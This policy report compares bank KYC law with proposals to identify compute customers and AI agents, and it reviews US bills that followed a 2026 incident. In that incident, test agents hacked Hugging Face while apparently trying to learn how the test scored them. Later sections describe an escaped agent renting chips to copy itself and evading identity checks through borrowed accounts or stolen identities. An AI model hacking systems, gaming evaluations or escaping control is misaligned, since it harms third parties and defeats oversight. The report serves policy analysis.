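Banks must still identify the owners of their corporate customers because the 2016 rule remains in force (Mondaq, *FinCEN Ends Corporate Transparency Act Requirement For U.S. Persons*, 2026). However, they have lost a database that they had hoped would help them do this (Sanneh, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, 2026). FinCEN is also preparing to rewrite the 2016 rule (Sanneh, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, 2026).

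The rule on investment advisers has an even longer history. The Treasury first proposed one in 2003, withdrew it in 2008, tried again in 2015 and adopted it in 2024. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes Two‑Year Delay Of The Investment Adviser AML Rule*, supporters of the latest delay wanted time to build programmes, while opponents pointed to continuing risks to national security. FinCEN sided with the supporters and said it would use the time to fit the rule to different kinds of firm.

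In April 2026 FinCEN proposed the reform that matters most to banks, a change in how regulators judge compliance programmes. Examiners can now criticise a bank for missing paperwork even if its programme works. The proposal would separate the design of a programme from its daily operation and concentrate enforcement on significant failures. FinCEN accepts that no bank can catch every suspicious payment, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). Federal bank supervisors would also have to consult FinCEN before taking major action. These changes could reduce the pressure on banks to report everything. Penalties have grown since the Bank of Boston was fined in 1985, with TD Bank paying about $3 billion in 2024.

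But the proposal keeps the basic parts of a programme that section 352 requires. For the first time, it would also require every covered firm to have a process for assessing its risks (Mondaq, *Treasury And Banking Regulators Propose Rules To Overhaul AML/CFT Supervision And Enforcement*, 2026). It leaves the rules on SARs and cash reports unchanged, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026), so the threshold for cash reports would stay at $10,000.

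The administration also expanded some reporting requirements. In March 2025, ten days before it exempted US companies, FinCEN ordered money transmitters and currency exchanges in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. It later raised the threshold to $1,000. FinCEN said it was targeting drug cartels, and it used a geographic targeting order, a tool that section 353 had strengthened.

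### What the courts have allowed

Courts have been more willing to uphold what Congress enacted than what FinCEN added. The Corporate Transparency Act is the clearest example of their willingness to uphold a statute. A federal court in Alabama declared it unconstitutional in March 2024, but the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on 16 December 2025. According to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality Of Corporate Transparency Act*, the court held that Congress could regulate anonymous business dealings because they affect interstate commerce, and that a "uniform and limited reporting requirement" did not on its face violate the Fourth Amendment.

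By then hardly any company had to report, but the government was still defending the law. It told the Supreme Court that a future administration might restore the reporting requirement, as the National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026) notes. The Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026. Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026) reports that 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to overturn the exemption. They argue that the Treasury may exempt some companies but may not nullify the Act by regulation. The argument is a serious one because the exemption covers more than 99.9% of companies.

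The rule on home purchases fared worse. Money launderers like to buy property without a mortgage because no lender then checks where the money comes from. Since 2016 FinCEN had used geographic targeting orders to make title insurers in a few cities report such purchases when the buyer was a company. The new rule extended reporting to the whole country and to transfers of any value, and required a form with 111 fields, according to Mondaq's *What Is Going On With FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Rule?* (2026).

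A title company in Texas sued over the rule. The BSA lets the Treasury demand reports of "any suspicious transaction", and the judge ruled that a purchase isn't suspicious merely because a company pays cash. A federal court in Florida had already upheld the rule. According to Mondaq's *Two Federal Courts, One Rule In Limbo*, that court read the law as letting FinCEN treat a whole class of transactions as risky, even if many of them are innocent.

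The Texas reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "suspicious". It also matters more for the future, because it would stop FinCEN from extending routine reporting to new kinds of transaction this way unless Congress passed a new law. FinCEN appealed in May 2026.

In July 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld a temporary block on FinCEN's order on reporting cash near the border, agreeing that the order would probably cause a money services business irreparable harm, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Block On FinCEN Border Cash Reporting Reqs*.

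### How well the ratchet fits

Higgs's main prediction holds. The sections of Title III that contain most of its new duties and powers have stayed in force for 25 years under four presidents, including Donald Trump, who promised to cut regulation. Banks must know far more about their customers than they had to on 10 September 2001.

The timing does not match Higgs's theory, in which governments expand during a crisis and partly shrink afterwards. The reach of these rules kept growing after the crisis and peaked around the beginning of 2025. If the theory allows the retreat to come more than twenty years later and for unrelated reasons, it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

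It is also unclear how much of the growth the attacks caused. Congress had passed major laundering laws in 1970, 1986 and 1994, so the powers were already growing before 2001. Most rich countries have since adopted similar duties under the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, though many had suffered no comparable attack. Cowen raised this objection using Sweden as an example. The attacks clearly brought forward the foreign-bank rules and the identity checks, but the rules on company ownership and stablecoins might well have come anyway.

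The cutbacks of 2025 and 2026 fell almost entirely on rules made after 2015 or on proposals that had never taken effect. The older rules may have lasted because they were passed in a crisis, but they have also had longer to settle, and they fall mainly on banks, which have the staff to comply. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in calmer times after twelve years of work, lost nearly all its reach within fifteen months of taking effect. It applied to millions of small firms that had never dealt with FinCEN.

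Congress has not repealed the ownership law, so a later administration could bring back the registry. It would have to collect the information from tens of millions of companies again, because FinCEN plans to delete the reports it holds on US owners.

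## How would customers of computing power and AI agents be identified?

Compute providers would identify their customers roughly as banks do, by collecting names and payment details and verifying some of them. An AI agent would have a digital credential naming the firm and the person responsible for it. The compute rules are much closer to becoming law, because the Commerce Department published a complete draft in January 2024, while most designs for agent identifiers still appear only in research papers. Neither approach works well when an agent rents computers or spends money through somebody else's account.

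### A scheme for the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to run KYC checks, modeled on the BSA and Title III. The checks were meant to identify who was building the most capable AI models. Training such a model takes so much computing power that most developers rent it, so the provider is in a good position to notice. A provider can also cut off access to a rented chip at any time, whereas the government can't recall a chip that has left the country.

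The checks would start once a customer's chips had performed a set number of calculations. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out this number without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the amount used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which cost an estimated $50 million to train. They expected this to cover a handful of models at first and more every year, and wanted the government to keep revising the threshold.

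For a customer above the threshold, a provider might have to:

1. record the company's registration, tax number, directors and board;
2. record the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner and key manager;
3. check these details against government registers;
4. ask what the computing power is for and, where relevant, who else will use it;
5. watch for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose;
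6. report "high-risk" customers to the government, such as a firm on a sanctions list or one whose funding is unclear.

Steps 4 and 5 would require more than section 326 does for ordinary bank customers. They resemble the 1998 "Know Your Customer" draft, but that draft covered everyone with a bank account. This scheme would cover a small number of companies, most of which already negotiate orders this large with a provider's sales staff.

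Egan and Heim also address customers who approach the threshold gradually. The provider would get a warning when a customer reached 50% of the threshold and another at 80%, and would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing the checks.

Egan and Heim admit that a customer could split one project among several providers, just as launderers split cash deposits. Providers could compare customer lists to catch this, but competitors who share information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. They also admit that a provider knows how many chips a customer is using but usually not what for. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which is designed so that even the provider can't see what the customer is running.

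Shell companies are a problem here too. Egan and Heim hoped that the federal register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would help providers identify who owns them. The Treasury has since exempted all US companies from that register.

The scheme would also not cover a developer that trains models in its own data centre, because the developer is not a customer of a computing provider. Egan and Heim wanted the option of covering such firms but thought that doing so would probably require a new executive order.

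### The Commerce Department's draft rule

The Commerce Department's proposal is broader but shallower. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a draft regulation for any US firm that rents out servers on which customers can run their own software. It sets no minimum size and covers free trials. It was originally meant to catch foreign hackers, who rent American servers for an attack and move to new ones before investigators can identify them.

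Each provider would have to run a written customer identification programme, a term taken from banking. The provider would collect at least the following from everyone who applies for an account:

- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet (IP) addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account

If the customer is a company, the provider would collect the same details about its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or substantially controls it. The provider would then verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign owners, using documents or other sources. It would keep the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

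Americans would have to give their details, but providers would not have to verify them. A hacker abroad could therefore try to pass as an American by using a stolen card and a rented American IP address. The bureau evidently saw this problem, because it asked for comments on whether the required details would let providers tell foreign customers from American ones.

Under the draft, an American reseller counts as a provider and has the same duties, though it may adopt the programme of the firm whose computing power it sells. An American provider that uses a foreign reseller must make sure the reseller runs a programme of the same standard, and must give the government a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. If the provider learns that the reseller hasn't fixed a failing, it has 30 days to end the relationship.

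This is stricter than anything Harris Bank faced in 1998. But the American provider would mostly see the reseller's procedures and some statistics, not its customer list. Under such a rule, Harris Bank would have known how Standard Bank checked its clients, but still might not have known that Hanover Bank was one of them.

Under a separate part of the draft, a provider that knows a foreign customer is training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks must report this within 15 days. The report would name the customer and its beneficial owners, estimate the number of calculations, give the start and end dates, and describe how the customer protects the finished model from theft. A foreign reseller would report to the American provider, which would pass the report on. Deliberately avoiding the facts would count as knowledge, much as wilful blindness does under the 1986 laundering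 law.

The draft sets no size threshold for the model. The bureau planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed. The executive order behind this part of the draft had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, on a computing cluster above a certain size.

The draft has a version of section 311. If the commerce secretary finds "reasonable grounds" to conclude that a foreign person, or people in a foreign country, use American servers for cyberattacks, he can restrict or forbid accounts for that person or for customers anywhere in that country. One heading adapts section 311's wording to describe foreigners "of primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern". As in Title III, the secretary must consult other departments, weigh the burden on American firms and notify Congress within ten days. A measure lapses after 365 days unless he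 extends it. The draft's introduction has a measure taking effect after 30 days, but its text gives providers 180.

### Legal basis, objections and status

The draft is based on two executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, on identifying foreign customers, on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, added the reports on AI training and the duties for foreign resellers. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so those additions have lost their stated basis.

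Both orders drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law presidents use to impose sanctions. The act deals with foreign threats, which helps explain why the draft leaves Americans unverified. Extending the checks to them would probably take an act of Congress. Under the same law, a civil violation can bring a penalty of $250,000 or more, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

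The bureau had asked for comments on the idea in September 2021 and received 21, so there was nothing like the public campaign against the 1998 bank rule. According to Bureau of Industry and Security, many commenters supported keeping records on customers, but they also raised several objections:

- Skilled hackers would evade identity checks.
- The checks would cost a lot. Providers had no common practice, though most already asked for an email address and a means of payment.
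- Foreign customers might move to providers in other countries if the government could cut them off.
- Collecting the data might conflict with privacy laws in Europe and California.

In response, the bureau left out identity numbers, which it decided would be too burdensome, and let each provider design its own checks. It also offered an exemption to providers that run an approved programme against abuse, which would involve watching for warning signs in customers' behaviour. That might work better than collecting names for catching hackers. The draft also limits which employees can see the records, which partly addresses the privacy complaint that the bank regulators left unanswered in 1999.

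The cost is uncertain because the bureau didn't know how many firms resell computing power. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't sell cloud computing.

The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. A March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the rule as unfinished in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

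### Renting American chips abroad

The government has also dealt with these customers through export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The Commerce Department had decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

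The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate remote access to a controlled chip as well as its shipment. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced the Senate version the month before (U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025)), and it went to the Banking Committee, which Gramm chaired when H.R. 3886 died.

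The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The chipmaker Nvidia had been warning customers that the bill could expose them to legal action.

The Act gives the department a power and leaves the details to later rules, so it is not itself a know-your-customer (KYC) law. But a provider has to know which customers are Chinese before it can refuse them, so Crowell & Moring expects companies to need better customer checks.

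The Commerce Department then did part of this without the Act, through a rule published on 19 November 2026 that took effect the same day. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows the chips will be used to give customers from China or certain other countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether they have such customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

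The rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much computing the chips can do at once. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

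The department had already used licences in this way. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows exports of certain chips to China only if the buyer has "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely.

By the end of 2026, some compute providers had to ask who their customers were. The rule requiring this was motivated by competition with China, and it gives data centres no reason to check whether customers are American or whether they are people.

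### One training run and one small rental

Suppose a Brazilian company rents 120,000 H100 chips from an American provider to train a model. At 40% of its maximum speed, each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Together, the chips perform about 4.1 × 10²⁴ a day. At $2 per chip-hour, the company pays $5.76 million a day.

Suppose an AI agent has escaped its operator's control and pays $2,688 to rent eight H100 chips for a week to run a copy of itself. Eight H100s are enough to run many large models, and in that week they perform about 1.9 × 10²¹ calculations.

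| Test | The company's training run | The agent's rental |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's threshold, about 2 × 10²⁵ (a common estimate for GPT-4) | Warnings on days 3 and 4, full checks by day 5 | Reaches 0.01% of it |
| Commerce draft, identity checks | Provider verifies the company and its foreign owners | Provider takes a name and payment details, and verifies them only if the customer appears foreign |
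| Commerce draft, report on AI training, using the provisional 10²⁶ | Reaches the figure on day 25, but the report is due within 15 days of the provider knowing the plan | None |

In practice, a company needs a contract to rent 120,000 chips, so the provider would identify it before it started using them. The agent could rent its eight chips for almost 200 years before reaching Egan and Heim's threshold.

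Lowering the threshold to catch the agent would also catch thousands of students and small businesses that rent eight chips. The agent could also get past the identity check. It could use an account its operator already has, so the provider would have no new customer to check. It could give the name and payment card of a real American, whose identity the provider doesn't have to verify. Or it could pay a person to open the account. If the agent broke into someone else's computers instead, it would not be a customer, and the check would not apply.

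Egan and Heim address this case in a footnote. They imagine an AI model that spreads like a computer worm and tries to obtain more computing power, and they want providers to verify that every customer is a real legal entity. Their main scheme would not require that check for small orders. They also suggest combining their scheme with the 2021 executive order, with light checks for everyone and full checks above the threshold. That combination would at least force the agent to steal or borrow an identity, and give investigators a payment and an IP address to trace.

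### What an agent identifier attests

The second kind of proposal attaches identification to the agent itself. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and his colleagues developed it over several papers. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), they write that an identifier shows whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. A unique identifier could link an action to the agent's user, the developer that built the model, and the deployer (the firm that runs the agent and offers it to users). An "agent card" could hold further details.

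A popular model may be running in millions of conversations at once, so knowing its name doesn't help much in working out who did what. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Chan and his colleagues, therefore attaches the identifier to an instance, such as a particular chat session. They compare this to aircraft, where an identifier picks out one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about all aircraft of that type. They think identifiers are most justified where a system can have a large effect on the world, for example when it makes payments or contacts people.

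*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) gives a fuller list of contents. Most of them fall under three headings:

- **The model.** The credential includes a hash of the model and the software version. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
- **The people and firms responsible.** It names the agent's creator, deployer, owner and controller.
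- **The credential itself.** It has a pair of cryptographic keys, a creation date and, for a short-lived agent, an expiry date.

Some of these claims are easier to check than others. Anyone can test whether the agent holds the right key. The deployer's name is only as reliable as whoever issued the credential. The hash is the hardest to check, because a shop or bank dealing with the agent can't see the model's files and has to take the deployer's word that the hash belongs to the model now running.

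An identifier also doesn't show that the agent will behave. In this it resembles the identity checks in section 326.

### How someone would check and revoke it

An agent usually acts for somebody, so a seller needs to know who runs the agent and what the user has allowed it to do. For example, if a travel firm's agent tries to book a flight for Maria, the airline needs to know that the firm runs the agent and that Maria has allowed it to spend at most $500. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and his colleagues, addresses the user's permission. It builds on OpenID Connect and OAuth, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another.

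1. The travel firm registers the agent with an identity provider, which issues a credential with the firm's name and the agent's public key.
2. Maria signs in and approves a delegation, a digital statement that this agent may spend up to $500 on a flight to Lisbon before Friday.
3. The agent sends the airline its order with both documents, and signs the order with its private key.
4. The airline uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks that neither document has expired, that the issuer hasn't revoked them, and that the order is within Maria's limits.
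5. The airline stores the documents with the order, so that it can later show who authorised the purchase.

If the agent orders a $900 ticket, the airline can refuse without knowing how the model works, because it only has to compare two numbers. This is probably the design's most useful feature.

The airline can use an agent's identifier only if it works outside the travel firm's own systems. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* therefore distinguishes a local identifier, which is unique only within one organisation's domain, from a global one that anyone on the internet can look up. A global identifier can point back to the local one, so that the home organisation can confirm the agent exists.

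An issuer revokes a credential by marking it as invalid or declining to renew it. If credentials last an hour, a stolen one is useful for an hour at most, even at a shop that never checks for revocation. Revocation doesn't stop the agent from running, and it can still deal with anyone who doesn't check. To stop it, the deployer or the compute provider has to shut down the process. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and his colleagues suggest that identifiers could help with that, as process numbers in an operating system let an administrator pick out the program that is causing trouble.

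They also name two risks. Someone could steal an identifier and act under a respectable firm's name, and attackers could use publicly visible identifiers to choose whose agents to target, and which ones.

Payment companies have acted before any law required them to. In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed "mandates" to record what a user has allowed an agent to buy, much like Maria's $500 limit. Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which the agent signs its requests to a shop and the shop looks up the key to check the signature. Both companies have an interest in settling who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. Their systems establish that a payment is authorized, but do not cover what else the agent does.

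In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to AI agents and asked for comments. A concept paper is an early step, and private firms don't have to follow NIST's standards unless a law or contract requires it. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey from that April, found that no technical standard covered delegation from beginning to end and that the United States had no federal law on AI identity. It adds that no country had settled who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions.

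### The agent that carries no identifier

All of this works for agents whose operators want others to trust them, but an agent that has escaped control or works for a criminal will probably leave out its identifier.

The airline then receives an order with no credential attached. The order may come from a person, an ordinary program such as a price-comparison tool, or an agent concealing what it is, and the airline can't easily tell which. If it refuses every such order, it loses its human customers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that a service that deals only with agents can require identifiers from all of them, but that this is harder for a service that also deals with other visitors. Giving every program an identifier may not be feasible, because traditional software doesn't have them.

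One option is to require people to prove that they are human. A bank could then treat anything without proof of either kind as suspect. That would close much of the gap, but everyone would have to identify themselves for things they can now do anonymously, and the public rejected a milder demand in 1999. A narrower version would require proof only for risky actions, such as making large payments or renting servers. Chan and his colleagues think identifiers are most justified in roughly these settings.

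An AI agent that works through its operator's account, or through a person it has paid, would be hidden behind a customer with real credentials, and every identity check would succeed. The nearest equivalent in banking is the shell company, which John Mathewson's clients used to hide their identities.

An identifier rule could still help against such agents. If nearly all legitimate agents carried identifiers, investigators would have fewer unidentified ones to look through. The law could also punish a firm that removes the identifier from an agent it runs. The two kinds of proposal are more useful together, because every agent has to run somewhere and the compute provider's records may lead to a responsible person when the agent has no identifier.

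### How ready each proposal is

To be ready to become law, a proposal needs a legal text, clear definitions, a threshold for when it applies, an agency to run it, and a tested technical standard. The table grades five proposals on these points as of the end of 2026. It excludes bills introduced in Congress after July of that year.

| Proposal | Legal text | Definitions | Threshold | Agency | Tested standard |
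|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's KYC scheme | No | Partly | Partly: GPT-4's level, under regular review | Partly: a new Commerce unit | Partly: chip-hours yes, detecting split orders no |
| Commerce draft rule | Yes | Yes | Identity checks need none; AI reports lack a final one | Yes | Partly: identity checks yes, detecting training no |
| Remote Access Security Act | Yes, passed by the House | Partly: details left to Commerce | No: left to Commerce | Yes | No |
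| Agent identifiers (Chan and colleagues) | No | Partly | No: only examples of risky settings | No | No |
| Authenticated delegation (South and colleagues) | No | Yes, in technical terms | No | No | Partly: sign-in standards yes, the additions for agents no |

The Commerce draft is by far the closest to ready. Officials could revise it in months, since they already have the definitions, duties and penalties, and an office in the bureau to run it. Its main defect is that it would check only foreigners who rent servers, while an escaped agent may well have an American operator and an American account.

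The Act scores well because Congress would only have to grant a power. Section 311 also began as a grant of power, and the Treasury took more than a year to make its first findings under it.

For AI agents, the lack of a supervising agency may matter more than the lack of legislative text. Congress could leave the details of section 326 to the Treasury and the bank regulators because those agencies already supervised the banks, and customers already had passports and driving licences that banks could check. No agency supervises the firms that run AI agents, and the agents have no comparable identity documents. If Congress ordered every firm to check agents' identities, the firms would first have to agree on what identification to ask for.

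## What did lawmakers do after the AI agent incidents of 2026?

Lawmakers proposed many rules for AI agents and enacted none. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. Title III became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By 4 September 2026, 45 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed none of the resulting bills. It still had passed none by 4 December, 136 days after the disclosure.

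### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. They ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one still in internal testing, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part (METR, August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

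PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* notes that Hugging Face had reported the breach a week before OpenAI's announcement. According to OpenAI's report, the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Agent identifiers could shorten such a delay only if the agents showed them.

Nobody died. According to FindLaw, OpenAI apologised and said the "primary lesson" was that safety and security must keep pace with what models can do. By the end of September, AI firms had disclosed several more cases in which their models hacked into outside systems, including government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

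### The two timelines

| Day | 2001, counted from the attacks | 2026, counted from OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| 8 | Administration gives Congress its draft law | |
| 23 | Senate committee approves the banking rules | |
| 36 | House passes its money-laundering bill | METR publishes its findings |
| 44 | Senate passes the final text | House members present the Stop Rogue AI Act |
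| 45 | Bush signs | All three bills pending |
| 70 | | AI executives sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 72 | | Press reports the AI Agent Accountability Act as introduced |
| 105 | | Democrats win both chambers in the midterm elections |
| 136 | | All four bills pending |

The comparison is a little unfair to the Congress of 2026, because August, which members usually spend away from Washington, took up most of the 45 days. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists ten members, nine of them Democrats, who joined the AI Kill Switch Act as cosponsors between 15 September and 5 October, so support was growing after day 45.

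### Proposals drafted before the disclosure

Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. They could do so because they already had a text. The draft on Lieu's website, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), carries the date 13 July. It would work like this:

1. A large developer must keep the technical ability to cut off users, suspend accounts and shut its AI system down.
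2. If there is a "covered incident", the developer must report it within 15 days. Examples are a system that sabotages an order to shut down, hides its actions from monitoring, or unintentionally causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
3. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, can order the developer to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. Defying the order can cost $20 million a day.
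4. The developer can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, which does not suspend the order, and can ask a federal appeals court for review within 60 days.

The fourth step offers more than section 311 of Title III, which has no challenge procedure of its own. Lieu's argument for the bill resembles the one the Treasury made for section 311 in 2000, when officials complained that they had no option between a warning and an embargo. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, points out that the Commerce Department had recently "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two models from the developer Anthropic.

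The bill might not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began in a test. OpenAI could also point out that the bill is aimed at systems that a company offers to others, and that it had not released one of the two models. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The drafters could not have known of the break-in when they wrote the exception, but the sponsors kept the exception when they introduced the bill as a response to the break-in.

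The bill would require developers to be able to suspend an account, but would not require them to find out who holds it. The developer's switch also would not work on a stolen copy of a model running on chips that somebody rented elsewhere.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the other bill of 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Developers of the most advanced models would have to undergo independent audits by organisations that the Commerce Department accredits, publish information about their models and report serious incidents. These duties would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Lawmakers Push AI 'Kill Switch' After Horrifying 'Rogue' ChatGPT Incident* attributes a proposal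 for security audits to six House members, which is almost certainly this bill.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes another power in the bill, which would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". It covers a developer's internal use of a model, so it fits an accident during testing better than the AI Kill Switch Act does. But the secretary would have to show a much more serious danger than a break-in at one company.

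The bills cover similar models. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act's threshold is $100 million worth of rented computing power, which buys about 7 × 10²⁵ calculations at $2 per hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its maximum speed. The AI Kill Switch Act also covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

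The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published on 4 June. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In June, Moran had also introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

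Before the disclosure, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. He said the incident showed why government agencies should have "visibility throughout the process". Under his July policy framework, the standards agency NIST would lead the testing instead, according to Crowell & Moring. Neither version has become law.

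### Proposals written afterwards

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, presented the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September. Gottheimer said it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", according to IANS, an Indian news agency. That overstates what the bill would do. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it would give NIST a year to write standards under which an organisation keeps a machine-readable inventory of the agents on its network, checks what they do and stores logs that nobody can secretly alter.

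Federal agencies would apply the standards, and the bill would push contractors bidding for federal work to meet them. The standards would be voluntary for everyone else. A hospital that followed them could learn which agents its suppliers had installed and who built them. Each inventory covers only one organisation's systems, so an airline could not look up an unknown agent that tried to book a ticket. Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security, supports the bill, as do other companies and trade groups.

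Warner also has a bill on agents, the AI AGENT Act. Sabin reports that it would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet the firms that sell agents. Crowell & Moring adds that verified agents would get access to major online platforms. That access would give operators a reason to have their agents verified, but offering it would not stop an agent that can break in without permission.

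On 30 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported as introduced by 1 October. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, it would extend the federal law against hacking in two directions:

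- It would cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.
- It would cover a developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

Developers could face criminal charges as well as lawsuits. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that existing law might fall short because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a standard lawmakers wrote for human defendants. The bill's recklessness test would ease that problem. But prosecutors would still have to know who ran the agent, and the bill does not require agents to carry identification.

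The day before the hearing, AI executives met President Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, and signed the White House accord, which commits them to "layers of controls and audits" within their companies. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", Roll Call reported. Hawley had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the hearing, but Altman declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

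| Proposal | Drafted before 21 July? | Would it identify agents or compute customers? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's testing proposal | Yes | No | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as a June draft | Not among its main duties | Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | No | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI AGENT Act | Part of Warner's July framework | Agents whose vendors seek approval | Not law |
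| Stop Rogue AI Act | No | Agents on an organisation's own network, mostly voluntarily | Introduced |
| White House accord | No | Not among its main commitments | Signed, not binding |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | No | No | Introduced |

None of these proposals would require compute providers to identify their customers, and none adopted the Commerce Department's 2024 draft on that subject.

### What Congress passed or nearly passed instead

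Congress enacted one law during this period that bears on AI, though it doesn't regulate what AI agents do. On 3 December, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for energy projects. It also requires new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply, according to Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

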